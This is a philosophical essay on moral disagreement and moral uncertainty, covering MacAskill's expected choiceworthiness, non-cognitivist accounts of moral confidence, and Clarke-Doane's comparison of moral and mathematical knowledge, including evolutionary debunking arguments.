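Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would lead most people to agree, even in a future with no wars or disasters to prevent it. The agreement they have in mind would require most people with power to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and to want to act on it. Approximate agreement would not be enough, because Moorhouse and MacAskill argued in an earlier essay that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value.

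They give several reasons for not relying on existing agreement. One is that people agree most about things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure malaria. But if they had the technology to produce exactly the lives they favoured, the first might choose endless bliss with hardly any desires, which would appal the second.

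People also have reasons to fit in. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, as other Americans do, but it's doubtful that both groups reached this view by careful reasoning.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people have hardly begun to reflect. People whose values are similar now could come to disagree widely after much more reflection, just as two people who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

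This comparison assumes that the walkers aren't heading for the same place. If they both had compasses and wanted to reach the same town, a longer walk would bring them together. So the comparison shows only that people's being close together now is no evidence that they would stay close. It doesn't show that they would diverge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill take little reassurance from past moral progress either. Attitudes to slavery and to women have improved by modern standards, but anyone with modern values would think so. Some of the progress also happened because the victims could protest, which chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do.

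Their main argument covers both moral realism and its alternatives. If moral realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs, but the truth might be so strange that they wouldn't want to act on it or would avoid learning it. If what is right for each person depends on that person's own idealised attitudes, people would be more willing to act on the answer, but there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same one.

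Two people who both become classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what counts as pleasure, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that if no fact about value guides the two people, their chance of agreeing is like that of two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. The two utilitarians would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far they were willing to change.

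This is a good argument against expecting complete agreement, but it is much less worrying for someone who only wants to know whether torture is wrong, or whether Marta's brother should lie to the patient. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best use of a galaxy would still agree about torture in almost any real case, and most of their opponents would agree with them.

MacAskill once estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value. He now estimates 5–10%. The increase doesn't mean he expects everyone to agree. The Forethought essay describes a more promising route, in which a minority find the right view and bargain with everyone else. For example, one group could fill the Milky Way with the kind of society most people would like, while another used all the other reachable galaxies as it pleased.

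People already make smaller deals of this kind. In one of the essay's examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed their mind.

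## Uncertainty about what is valuable

Annie and Bob can make their deal because each of them knows what they care about. People are often unsure of this, even when they know everything else that matters to a decision. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat at a nice restaurant or buy four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she has to give it away, because she isn't sure how much she owes to distant strangers.

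Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. It is tempting to conclude that there must be something for Alice to find out:

1. People can know all the relevant ordinary facts and still be unsure what is right or valuable.
2. Being unsure means having some confidence in each of several answers.
3. Confidence in an answer makes sense only if there is a correct answer.
4. So there is a correct answer, and people know it only in part.

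The first premise is hard to deny. MacAskill and his co-authors add that people *should* often be unsure, because ethical arguments are difficult, equally thoughtful people disagree about them, and people tend to be overconfident. In psychological studies, people who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. Researchers can't check answers to moral questions in the same way, but it would be surprising if people judged their own reliability better on those questions.

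Expressivists have trouble with the second premise, because they don't think moral judgements are beliefs that a person could hold more or less confidently.

The third premise is the weakest. In the nineteenth century, astronomers tried to work out the orbit of Vulcan, a planet that some of them believed was closer to the Sun than Mercury. They were uncertain about its orbit and could have bet on it, but the planet does not exist. Alice's uncertainty likewise shows that she assumes there is an answer, but she could be wrong, and an error theorist would say that she is. She could even allow for this by assigning some probability to there being no correct answer.

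The argument establishes at most that moral judgements are beliefs, which is a problem for expressivists but not for error theorists. It doesn't establish that there are moral facts.

### Choosing dinner

Alice has to decide what to do with her £20 before philosophers resolve their disagreements, and most of the book is about how people in her position should choose.

Suppose Marta's sister is choosing between a meat meal and a vegetable meal. She is 80% confident that animal suffering matters little and 20% confident that it matters a lot. The invented scores below represent what MacAskill and colleagues call "choiceworthiness", the strength of the reasons for choosing an option.

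| | Suffering counts little (0.8) | Suffering counts greatly (0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat meal | 10 | −100 | −12 |
| Vegetable meal | 8 | 8 | 8 |

To get each meal's expected score, she multiplies its score under each view by her credence in that view (her confidence, from 0 to 1) and adds the results. The meat gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12. The vegetable meal gets 8 under either view. If she should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, she should order the vegetables, even though she thinks there is probably nothing much wrong with the meat. With these scores, she would need to be more than about 98% confident that animal suffering counts for little for the meat to score higher.

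A simpler rule is to follow whichever moral theory seems most likely, but the result depends on how people count theories. Suppose a woman is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in a theory that forbids killing, and she could kill one person to save ten. Under this rule, she should kill. She then learns that there are two slightly different versions of utilitarianism, and is 30% confident in each. Both versions still imply that she should kill, but the theory she finds most likely is now the one that forbids it. It would be strange for her decision to depend on a distinction that makes no difference to this case.

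MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. Moral truths, if there are any, could hardly have been different, but people can still be uncertain about them, as they can about the digits of pi. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 if it's a 7. The digit isn't a 7, but 10 cents is a fair price for someone who doesn't know that.

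They also imagine someone who is sure it would be wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is missing a fact about what chickens experience or a moral fact about what makes something a person. It seems odd that she should have to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

### Comparing the stakes

The method requires Marta's sister to know both how each theory ranks the options and how the gaps between options on one theory compare with the gaps on the other.

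The result depends on the size of each scale's units, but not on where either scale starts. If she added 1,000 to both scores in the second column, both totals would rise by 200 and the vegetables would still win. The meat is better by 2 on the first view, and the vegetables are better by 108 on the second. Since she is four times as confident in the first view, the vegetables win only if the second gap is more than four times as large as the first. If she divided both scores in the second column by 100, they would represent the same view of animal suffering, but the meat would win by 7.8 to about 6.4.

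MacAskill and colleagues think that people can often make these comparisons. In one of their examples, Rebecca doesn't know whether a good life is a pleasant one or one in which she realises her potential. She could live for pleasure alone, or devote herself to study with almost no pleasure. She could also have nearly all the pleasure of the first life and nearly all the study of the second, missing only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. The third life is obviously the sensible choice, which suggests that people can compare the two theories at least roughly.

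It's much less obvious how to compare a theory about animal suffering with one on which only the quality of the dinner matters. For theories that have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues propose adjusting the scores so that they are equally spread out on each theory. If the two meals were the only options, the gap between their scores would then be the same on both theories, and the meat would win because the theory that favors it is more probable.

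A moral realist can say that the right way to compare the theories is one more fact that people don't know. If there is no such fact, the sister's credences could all be reasonable and still not determine what she should order.

### What the credences are about

The total for the meat is −12 no matter what the sister has 0.2 credence in, so the method could be good advice even if moral realism were false.

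For a realist, the 0.2 is her confidence that animal suffering counts greatly, regardless of what anyone would think after reflection. For an idealising subjectivist, it is a prediction about what she would care about after ideal reflection. For Yudkowsky, it concerns the answer to a question she is already asking, which makes it partly logical uncertainty. An error theorist thinks it isn't about anything real and that she should have no confidence in either view.

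These interpretations differ on what should change her mind. Suppose her brother thinks about animals for years and then gives up meat. On the realist's interpretation, he is like a second doctor who has examined the same patient and reached a different diagnosis, so she should take his opinion seriously. On the subjectivist's, his conclusion is mostly evidence about *his* values. It is evidence about hers only if they would respond to the same arguments in similar ways, which is plausible for siblings and less so for strangers. The argument that disagreement should make people less confident is therefore stronger if realism is true.

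The subjectivist's interpretation also fails if reflection has no single outcome. Suppose 20% of the reasonable ways of reflecting would lead the sister to care greatly about animals and 80% would not. She might still write down 0.2 and 0.8, but these would no longer be probabilities that a claim is true. She could learn everything about herself without either number moving to 0 or 1. How she should choose in that case is a different problem.

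### Certainty and importance

Expressivists and other non-cognitivists think moral judgements are desires or similar attitudes, not beliefs. This makes it hard for them to explain moral confidence, which Ridge's reply to Egan depends on.

Michael Smith set out the difficulty in 2002, and Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson developed it in 2009, although MacAskill and colleagues found an earlier version in a Swedish textbook from 1990. It arises because moral judgements vary in both certainty and importance, while a desire varies only in strength. Marta's sister is almost certain that it's slightly wrong to cancel on a friend at the last minute, and she thinks there is a small chance that eating meat is gravely wrong. The strength of her aversion to cancelling can represent how certain she is that it's wrong or how wrong she thinks it is, but not both.

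Multiplying a person's confidence that an act is wrong by how wrong she thinks it would be doesn't capture both. A 90% confidence in a wrong of size 10 and a 10% confidence in a wrong of size 90 both come to 9, but they are very different states of mind. People who think moral judgements are beliefs can keep the two separate. If someone is 20% confident that an act is gravely wrong, "gravely wrong" is part of what she believes and 20% is how strongly she believes it.

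Non-cognitivists have tried to solve this problem in several ways. They could say that certainty is resistance to changing one's mind, but some people are completely certain of whatever they read in today's newspaper and will be just as certain of the opposite tomorrow. They could also say that importance is the strength of a desire and certainty is the strength of a desire to have that desire. But if a demon threatened to hurt your family unless you wanted to keep all your promises, you would very strongly desire to want to keep them, without being any more certain that you ought to.

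Like Blackburn, James Lenman explains doubt about whether eating meat is wrong as doubt about whether an improved version of oneself would disapprove of it. MacAskill and colleagues object that this captures only doubt about what that improved self would think. The sister might know what her improved self would think and still wonder whether it was right.

Michael Ridge's 2007 account leaves room for this further doubt. In it, her certainty also depends on how strongly she wants to do what such an adviser would approve of, relative to her other desires. But then she would become less certain about morality whenever she fell in love or developed a craving for ice cream, because her other desires would be stronger. If Ridge used the absolute strength of the desire instead, she would lose her moral certainty whenever she became depressed.

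Andrew Sepielli's proposal best separates certainty from importance. He takes moral judgements to be attitudes in favour of blaming, so someone can be weakly in favour of blaming meat-eaters severely, or strongly in favour of blaming them mildly. The strength of the attitude is the certainty, and the severity of the blame is the importance. However, a utilitarian may be certain that murder is wrong and still oppose blaming murderers, because she thinks blame does more harm than good. Depression is also a problem, since it can weaken someone's support for blaming anybody.

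MacAskill and colleagues conclude that non-cognitivists face considerable obstacles, but they don't claim to have shown that no account could work.

### Ambivalence as doubt

In *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, Makins (2022) argues that non-cognitivists can explain doubt as ambivalence, which means having conflicting attitudes towards the same thing. Ambivalence comes in degrees, can change over time, and varies with how motivated a person is. Makins also argues that it is suitably distinct from the other features of a moral judgement.

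This might help because a pair of attitudes can vary in both balance and strength, while a single desire can vary in only one way. Suppose the sister's attitudes to eating meat are 6 in favour and 2 against, and her attitudes to eating honey are 3 in favour and 1 against. The balance is three to one in both cases, but she has stronger feelings about meat. If depression halved all four numbers, the balance would stay the same, so on this version she wouldn't become less certain just because she was depressed.

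But people can be ambivalent without being in doubt. A woman who reports her brother to the police for a serious crime may be certain she is right and still be torn between justice and loyalty. Makins could reply that only attitudes to the act as a whole count. Makins would then have to explain how somebody can be both for and against the same act, all things considered.

People can also be in doubt without being ambivalent. Someone might think it is about 50% likely that insect suffering matters, yet have no feelings about insects. A non-cognitivist could deny that this person has made a moral judgement, but that seems hard to accept, because people ordinarily say things like "I have no idea whether insects matter".

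If Makins is right despite these cases, the second premise of the argument from moral uncertainty is false. Being unsure would be a conflict between attitudes, and neither attitude would have to be about an answer. But it isn't clear why anyone should multiply 0.2 by −100 if the 0.2 measures a conflict rather than a probability. Makins acknowledges that deciding how to act when ambivalent is a new challenge for non-cognitivists.

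### Can a realist be very uncertain?

Gloor thinks moral uncertainty also causes trouble for realists. Someone who is unsure about most moral questions has at best a blurry view of the moral facts, so it is unclear how they can be confident that these facts exist. He concludes that people who are widely uncertain about morality should either be uncertain about realism too or reject it, though he doesn't say that moral uncertainty is incoherent.

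A realist might reply that some moral truths are obvious, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong, so at least one moral fact exists and there may well be more. Gloor answers that a few claims nearly everyone accepts are no evidence that disputed questions, such as whether it is good to create more happy people, have answers. If realism means only that the obvious claims are true, he is willing to accept it, but he thinks it is too weak to deserve the name. A realist might add that the remaining facts could be impossible to discover even in theory. Gloor finds this unintelligible, because we can't call a fact "moral" without some idea of what would make it true.

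Another reply is that people can know that something exists without knowing exactly what it is. Someone who sees a large grey animal behind the bushes may not know whether it's an elephant, a hippo or a rhino, but can be sure that it belongs to some species. Early chemists were arguably in this position. Gloor answers that chemists developed agreed methods for settling their questions and moral philosophers haven't, so there may be nothing more definite for moral philosophers to discover.

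Gloor seems right that the wrongness of torture doesn't show that every question about future people has an answer. But the lack of an agreed method is mainly evidence that people can't find the answers, just as the number of coins in the fountain was odd or even though nobody counted them. Gloor could reply that we know what coins are and how to count them. His argument therefore depends on whether people can understand a moral question well enough to know that it has an answer without knowing how to find it. He also wants evidence that careful reasoners would agree, but this demand will worry realists less if they don't accept agreement as the test of moral truth.

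One reader objected that people can be morally uncertain without being realists, since error theory could be one of the possibilities they are unsure about. Gloor agreed and said his target was only *confident* realism.

He suggests replacing "moral uncertainty" with more precise descriptions. Marta's sister might be unsure what she would value after reflecting, in which case she can forecast it and try to improve the forecast. Her values might be under-defined, meaning nothing in her beliefs or psychology picks out one set of values as hers. Or she might be unsure whether realism is true, and decide to act as if it were. These call for different responses. More reflection is an obvious response to the first, but it may never settle the second.

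Gloor thinks people may also form moral convictions that other careful reasoners won't share. He compares them to an athlete who trains for marathons while knowing that "fit" could equally mean having a sprinter's body. Another reader couldn't see how to form a conviction safely, since he might hear a good argument against it tomorrow, and refusing to listen would be dangerous. Gloor replied that by a conviction he means little more than high confidence that one won't change one's mind. A conviction in this sense is partly a prediction, which can turn out to be wrong.

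### Is it worth finding out?

London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, under certain conditions, people should expect to benefit from thinking about their values. This matters because such thinking takes time, which may seem wasted if there is no fact to discover.

They model the refinement of values as dividing an option into more specific ones that the person hadn't previously distinguished. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first they see only a choice between sharing it and fighting over it. When they think about what "sharing" could mean, they discover that the arborist mostly wants the seeds and the baker mostly wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

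Their theorem concerns a person who refines the option that currently looks best into more specific options. Apart from some technical requirements, it assumes that the value the person gives the option now equals the value they expect, on average, to give it after thinking it over, and that they think the more specific options might differ in value. If thinking has no downside, the expected value of their best option afterwards is then strictly higher than the value of their best option now.

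Suppose Marta gives teaching a value of 10 and the law firm a value of 7. She hasn't asked herself whether she would rather teach trainees or university students, and would be equally likely to end up doing either. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the two teaching jobs will seem equally good, at 10 each. Otherwise one will seem worth 14 and the other 6, and she has no idea which. The average is 10 in both cases, but if she thinks about it first, she can pick the better job. Her expected value is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14, or 12. Thinking adds 2, so it's worth doing if the effort takes away less than that. If each further distinction would help less than the last, she should continue until the next one isn't worth the effort.

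Refinement can sometimes avoid the need to compare different values. Suppose Marta's brother scores telling the patient the truth at 9 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and lying at 2 and 6. He then divides telling the truth into a blunt conversation today, which scores 8.5 and −1, and a careful one tomorrow with her daughter present, which scores 9.5 and 7. The careful conversation scores higher than lying on both values, so he doesn't need to know how much kindness is worth in units of honesty. London and Mohseni prove only that refinement may reveal such an option, provided the person's expectations allow for it.

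The theorem doesn't need a prior fact about value. London and Mohseni begin by describing an ideal agent who has already valued every possible option in full detail, but the proof uses only what the actual person expects and the fact that the larger of two different numbers is greater than their average. It holds whether Marta discovers that she prefers university students or comes to prefer them while thinking about it.

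This also limits what the theorem shows. Suppose that, instead of thinking, Marta could take a pill that would make her love one of the two jobs at random and dislike the other. If her expectations were the same as before, both conditions would hold, and she would again expect to end up with a job she valued at 12 on average. The formal conditions allow this case, although London and Mohseni want refinement to make a person's existing commitments more precise. The expected gain gives Marta a reason to think or to take the pill only if she also regards her later scores as better guides than her present ones. Otherwise, both jobs are still worth 10 by her present standards, and she has gained nothing.

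## Moral and mathematical knowledge: proof, disagreement and reliability

Thinking about which job she prefers might give Marta a preference she didn't have before. But thinking about whether 1,957 is prime doesn't change whether it is. Mathematicians work without experiments, and most people still believe that they find things out. Philosophers since Plato have compared moral knowledge to mathematical knowledge, often in order to defend moral realism:

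1. There are mathematical facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels.
2. People know some of these facts by thought alone, and don't know others.
3. Moral facts would be no stranger than mathematical facts, and no harder to know.
4. So the strangeness of moral facts, and the difficulty of explaining how anyone could know them, are no reason to deny that they exist.

This argument is aimed at people who believe in mathematical facts but find moral ones too mysterious. Hilary Putnam thought there were many such people, and that they accepted arguments against moral realism that they would reject if used against mathematics. The argument doesn't prove that there are moral facts.

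Morality and mathematics do look alike in some ways. Marta's brother can't find out by experiment whether he should lie to the patient. If he can find out at all, he has to do it by thinking.

Critics usually attack the third step by arguing that mathematicians can prove things, agree with each other and contribute to science, while moral thinkers can't. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, examines these differences one by one and concludes that they matter much less than people suppose.

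### What a proof proves

A proof shows only that a statement follows from certain axioms. The philosopher James Rachels wrote that mathematics has proofs and that nobody can reach moral facts in this way, but people can also derive moral statements from axioms. For example, if the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, and lying to a patient would produce the most happiness, then lying to her is right. This proof is valid, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the first premise.

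Some standard mathematical axioms are far from self-evident, which counts against a reply Rachels could make, that mathematical axioms are self-evident and moral premises are not. The axiom of Replacement, for example, is roughly the claim that if a definite rule replaces each member of a set with something else, the results also form a set. Set theorists use it to count past the ordinary numbers. They call the first position after all the ordinary numbers ω, and it is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. If they replace each ordinary number *n* with ω + *n*, then by Replacement the results form a set, and this lets them go on to ω + ω, the first position after every ω + *n*.

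Many people who understand ω + ω find it obvious that counting can go that far. The axiom of Replacement is less obvious, and it also implies that far larger infinities exist, which is not obvious at all. Clarke-Doane thinks the axiom is plausible because of what it allows mathematicians to prove, much as a law of physics is plausible because of what it predicts. Bertrand Russell noticed in 1907 that axioms are often more doubtful than the theorems they imply.

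Mathematicians learn from a proof what they would have to accept along with an axiom. If they dislike the result, they can either accept it or drop the axiom. This resembles reflective equilibrium, the method Marta's brother used when he weakened his principle about lying because he was surer about a particular case.

*Intuition and Observation* (Ash and Clarke-Doane, 2023) discusses the view that intuitions support axioms the way observations support scientific laws. It argues that the two cases differ decisively, because scientists agree on the data their laws must fit. If mathematicians lack such agreement, their position is closer to that of moral philosophers.

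Proof still gives mathematicians an advantage. They can follow a chain of reasoning for hundreds of pages and all agree that the conclusion follows, whereas a moral argument often meets an objection after two or three steps. But mathematicians could agree that a conclusion follows from the axioms without believing that the axioms are true.

### Two kinds of disagreement

Alex Rosenberg, quoted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2015), argues against comparing moral knowledge to mathematical knowledge. Mathematicians all agree that they know many truths with certainty, he says, so they may have some special way of perceiving them. If people had a similar moral sense, there would be little or no moral disagreement, but many moral disputes seem impossible to resolve.

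Clarke-Doane replies that disagreement about a subject can be widespread in two ways. People may disagree about many *kinds of statement* in the subject, or many *people* may disagree about something in it.

In the first sense, he thinks disagreement is as widespread in mathematics as in ethics. Hermann Weyl rejected a basic principle of calculus, which says that any collection of real numbers with an upper limit has a lowest upper limit. For example, the lowest upper limit of the numbers whose squares are less than 2 is the square root of 2. Edward Nelson rejected the axiom that every natural number has another one after it. George Boolos thought it reasonable to doubt the axiom that every set has a set of all its subsets, though he found nothing unclear in it. All three understood the mathematics, and none of them held the error theorist's view that mathematics as a whole is false.

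Apart from error theorists, Clarke-Doane knows of nobody who denies that 1 + 1 = 2 or that burning babies for fun is wrong. But people who agree on such claims can still disagree about much else. Nelson could accept that 7 is prime and still reject much of standard arithmetic, just as utilitarians and their opponents can agree that burning babies for fun is wrong and disagree about lying.

Disagreement in the second sense looks much more common in ethics, because nearly everyone has moral opinions and hardly anyone has opinions about set theory. Clarke-Doane thinks the relevant figure is the rate of disagreement among people who have a view. Suppose ten million people have a view about lying to patients and four million of them think it is always wrong, while 50 people have a view about some axiom and 20 of them reject it. The split is 40% to 60% in both cases, and the axiom isn't more self-evident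 just because few people have heard of it.

He says most mathematicians have no serious view about which axioms are true, because they study what follows from the axioms. Those who do have a view disagree so sharply that John Bell and Geoffrey Hellman compare their disputes to religious controversies. He adds that these disputes may be more worrying than moral ones, because personal interests and religious beliefs do less to explain them.

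This reply is only partly convincing. Clarke-Doane doesn't count the experts on each side, and people with unusual doubts may be more likely to take an interest in axioms. A mathematician who relies on Weyl's principle every day presumably accepts it in some sense, even if she has never asked whether it is true. If people like her count, agreement is overwhelming. But chess players also agree on how a bishop moves without thinking that the rules of chess are true. Agreement among mathematicians is therefore weaker evidence of a special mathematical sense than Rosenberg assumes, although ethics still seems more disputed.

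### Usefulness to science

Gilbert Harman (1977) pointed out that scientists use mathematics to explain what they observe, but never seem to need moral principles. An astronomer needs geometry to predict an eclipse, but not a view about whether lying is wrong.

W. V. O. Quine and Putnam had defended mathematical realism by appealing to the usefulness of mathematics. In what is known as the indispensability argument, they argued that people should believe in whatever their best scientific theories require. Those theories require numbers and functions, so people should believe in numbers and functions.

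A similar argument for moral facts would need a case in which a moral fact explains something better than non-moral facts do. The best-known example is that the badness of slavery might help explain the rise of abolitionism. But the suffering of enslaved people, and other people's beliefs about it, seem to explain this just as well. Clarke-Doane admits that moral explanations are much less impressive than mathematical ones.

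Hartry Field instead denied that science needs numbers. He argued that theories which mention numbers are convenient shorthand for better theories which don't. An electron's charge affects the things around it, but a function has no physical effects, so it is hard to see how it could explain a physical system's behavior. Scientific practice gives some support to the idea that functions are unlike electrons, since physicists demand evidence before they accept a new particle but not before they introduce a new function.

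The indispensability argument also leaves out a lot of mathematics. Science probably doesn't need the axiom of Replacement, for example, and Quine dismissed the highest parts of set theory as "mathematical recreation".

Paul Horwich still thinks mathematical beliefs are easier to justify than ethical ones. In his view, science supports a mathematical theory if the theory helps explain what happens in nature and is about physical things, as the geometry in general relativity is about spacetime. By contrast, nobody has established standards for justifying ethical beliefs. He suggests this is because it makes no practical difference whether those beliefs are true.

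Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, answers that this requires a clear line between mathematical and physical things, which modern physics doesn't provide. In the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, charged particles curve "internal spaces" attached to each point of spacetime. Even if physicists call these spaces physical, it is no easier to explain how anyone could have reliable beliefs about them than about numbers.

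That is a good reply to anyone who thinks physics makes mathematical knowledge unmysterious, but it works less well against Horwich's claim about justification. An unclear boundary between mathematics and physics doesn't give moral claims any of the experimental support that the geometry of spacetime has. So Harman seems to have found a real difference, but only for the parts of mathematics that science uses.

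### Having a reason and being reliable

In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane (2015) distinguishes defending a belief from explaining why beliefs of that kind tend to be true. Suppose a man in Leeds has hundreds of detailed beliefs about the contents of a locked room in Lima. He may have arguments for them, but if it seems impossible to explain how they could match what is in the room, he should probably stop trusting them.

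Paul Benacerraf raised this problem for mathematics in 1973. Numbers don't reflect light or leave traces, so it is hard to see how anyone could know about them. Benacerraf assumed that knowledge requires a causal connection, which many philosophers now deny. Field restated the problem without that assumption. In his version, people should give up their mathematical beliefs if it seems impossible *in principle* to explain why those beliefs would match the facts. This is known as the reliability challenge. It doesn't require people to have the explanation already, just as they could reasonably trust their eyes long before anyone understood how vision works.

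The indispensability argument may give people a reason to believe in numbers, but it doesn't explain how their beliefs about numbers come to be right.

Moral realists face a similar challenge, though Clarke-Doane thinks it may be easier to answer. "Osama bin Laden is wicked" is about a man, who can affect people, whereas "2 is prime" is about a number, which can't. The man's wickedness might still have no effects of its own. But being a restaurant may also have no effects beyond those of the cooks, tables and bills, and nobody finds it mysterious that people can recognise restaurants.

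A critic might say that anyone who knows about the cooks, tables and bills, and understands the word "restaurant", can work out that the place is a restaurant, but that someone could know everything bin Laden did, understand the word "wicked", and still coherently deny that he was wicked. Clarke-Doane replies that people can also coherently deny that restaurants exist, as do some philosophers who say there are only particles arranged in certain ways.

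This reply doesn't remove the worry. A philosopher who denies that restaurants exist still knows where to get lunch, but people who disagree about what is wicked may live very differently, so it matters more whether anything makes their moral opinions reliable.

### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses evolution to raise the challenge. She begins by claiming that natural selection has hugely influenced what people value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or attacked their own young, would soon have died out. Across many cultures, people think that they should return favours and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. They could have thought instead that kindness deserves punishment, but few do.

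Street thinks people inherited basic tendencies rather than finished moral opinions. One example is a pull towards feeding their young, which chimpanzees and birds may share. Culture and reflection then shaped these tendencies into judgements. She admits that her account of evolution is partly speculative and that her conclusions depend on its being roughly right.

Realists have to say how this influence relates to the independent truths about value that they believe in. If there is no relation, evolution has shaped people's judgements without regard to the truth, and most of those judgements are probably wrong, since it would take an extraordinary coincidence for them to be right.

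Realists could instead say that natural selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value. Street rejects this as bad science. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, and this explains why people care for their children without assuming that they ought to.

She thinks people who reject realism can avoid the dilemma. If what is valuable for Marta depends on her own attitudes, then evolution helped determine what is valuable for her when it shaped those attitudes, so there is no coincidence to explain.

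### Lions and numbers

If Street's argument also undermined belief in simple arithmetic, many people would conclude that the argument was flawed. Richard Joyce thinks evolution undermines moral beliefs but denies that it threatens arithmetic. An animal that sees one lion go behind a bush and then another is safer if it believes that two lions are there. According to Joyce, nobody can explain why it would help to believe that 1 + 1 = 2 without assuming that 1 + 1 *is* 2.

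Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, disagrees. He argues that a logical truth about lions is enough to explain why the animal survives. If there is exactly one lion on the left, exactly one on the right, and no lion in both places, then there are exactly two lions on the left or right. Logicians can state this using only "there is", "not", "and", "or", "if" and "the same as", without referring to numbers. The explanation doesn't use "1 + 1 = 2", which, taken literally, is about numbers.

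Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objected that this isn't general enough. A truth about lions explains why the belief helps with lions, but the belief also helps with cliffs, berries and rivals. It seems some more general truth must explain why creatures with this belief do better than those without it.

Clarke-Doane could use a more general principle of logic, which says the same about any properties, not just being a lion. He admits that many philosophers find knowledge of such principles as mysterious as knowledge of arithmetic. He also suggests using principles about parts and wholes, or a logical pattern that covers each case without stating one general truth. He makes these suggestions only briefly, so he hasn't fully answered the objection.

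He also argues that Joyce's conclusion wouldn't follow even if the explanation did need arithmetic. Every explanation implies all the truths of logic. If that were enough to show that people's beliefs about logic are reliable, showing this would be trivial, and it isn't.

### Two tests for coincidence

It isn't obvious what it would mean for true beliefs to be a "coincidence". Clarke-Doane considers two tests, which philosophers call sensitivity and safety. A belief is "sensitive" if people wouldn't have held it had it been false. It is "safe" if people couldn't easily have held a false belief instead.

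A broken thermometer that always reads 20°C shows why the first test matters. It may be right today, but it would have shown the same reading in a frost. The first test is harder to apply to 1 + 1 = 2, because 1 + 1 couldn't have been anything else. On the standard account, every "if" sentence about an impossible situation is true, so the belief passes automatically. If people take the impossible situation seriously, the belief seems to fail. Field thinks people would have had exactly the same mathematical beliefs even if the mathematical facts had been different.

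The belief that pain is bad gives the same results. If basic moral truths couldn't have been otherwise, as realists usually think, the belief passes automatically. But suppose, impossibly, that pain had felt exactly as it does without being bad. People would still have pulled their hands out of fires and called the burns bad, so the belief fails if the test covers impossible cases like this one.

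Failing the test in this way probably does not matter. Clarke-Doane points out that if particles arranged like a chair had somehow failed to make up a chair, people would still have believed there was a chair. Few people would stop believing in chairs for that reason.

The second test is easier to apply. Since 1 + 1 couldn't have been anything but 2, people could have gone wrong only by believing something else. Animals that thought 1 + 1 = 0 might have walked out in front of the lions, so people probably couldn't easily have come to believe this. If it is a necessary truth that pain is bad, people could also have gone wrong about that only by believing otherwise. Creatures that didn't mind pain would have let their wounds fester and left their hands in fires. So both beliefs seem safe, provided they are true.

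This is awkward for anyone who uses evolution to undermine moral beliefs. Stronger evidence that evolution was bound to give people a belief is also stronger evidence that they could not easily have believed anything else, which makes the belief safer if it is a necessary truth.

The second test gives a different result for more disputed beliefs. Marta's brother could easily have held a different view about lying to patients if he had grown up in another family. Set theorists could perhaps just as easily have adopted different axioms. In his reply to Horwich, Clarke-Doane accepts that people could easily have had false mathematical beliefs insofar as they could easily have had different ones. He tries to avoid this problem by adopting mathematical pluralism, the view that different axioms are each true of their own structures.

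### Are the two tests enough?

Clarke-Doane suggests that information can undermine all of a person's beliefs about a subject only by giving them reason to doubt that those beliefs pass both tests. Nobody has shown that evolution gives such a reason for basic moral beliefs, so Street's argument fails if this principle is true. Clarke-Doane says it is uncertain whether the principle is true.

An invented case suggests that a belief can pass both tests and still not deserve confidence. Suppose a woman learned as a child that the trillionth digit of pi is 7, and assumed somebody had calculated it. She then discovers that everyone in her village got the number from an ancient hymn, whose author chose it because it rhymed. The villagers would never have changed the hymn, so she couldn't easily have believed anything else. The digit couldn't have been different either. If the digit is 7, her belief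 passes both tests, but she should still lose her confidence in it.

Clarke-Doane could ask whether the same *method* would easily have led her to false beliefs about other digits. That seems the right question about the hymn, but it also raises a problem for moral beliefs. Evolution probably gave people both a tendency to distrust strangers and a dislike of pain. Many realists think the distrust often misleads people, so they need some reason to trust the same process in the case of pain.

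### Whom the comparison helps

Clarke-Doane concludes that it may be impossible to reject moral realism because of worries about knowledge while remaining a realist about mathematics. He develops this argument in his 2020 book *Morality and Mathematics*. In his 2024 summary of the book, *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, he says this is a problem for many naturalists, who believe in the world that science describes, including its mathematics, but reject moral facts.

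Such a naturalist can still use Harman's point to defend the mathematics that science needs. But they can't easily accept all of standard set theory while rejecting moral facts just because nobody can observe them or explain how people know about them.

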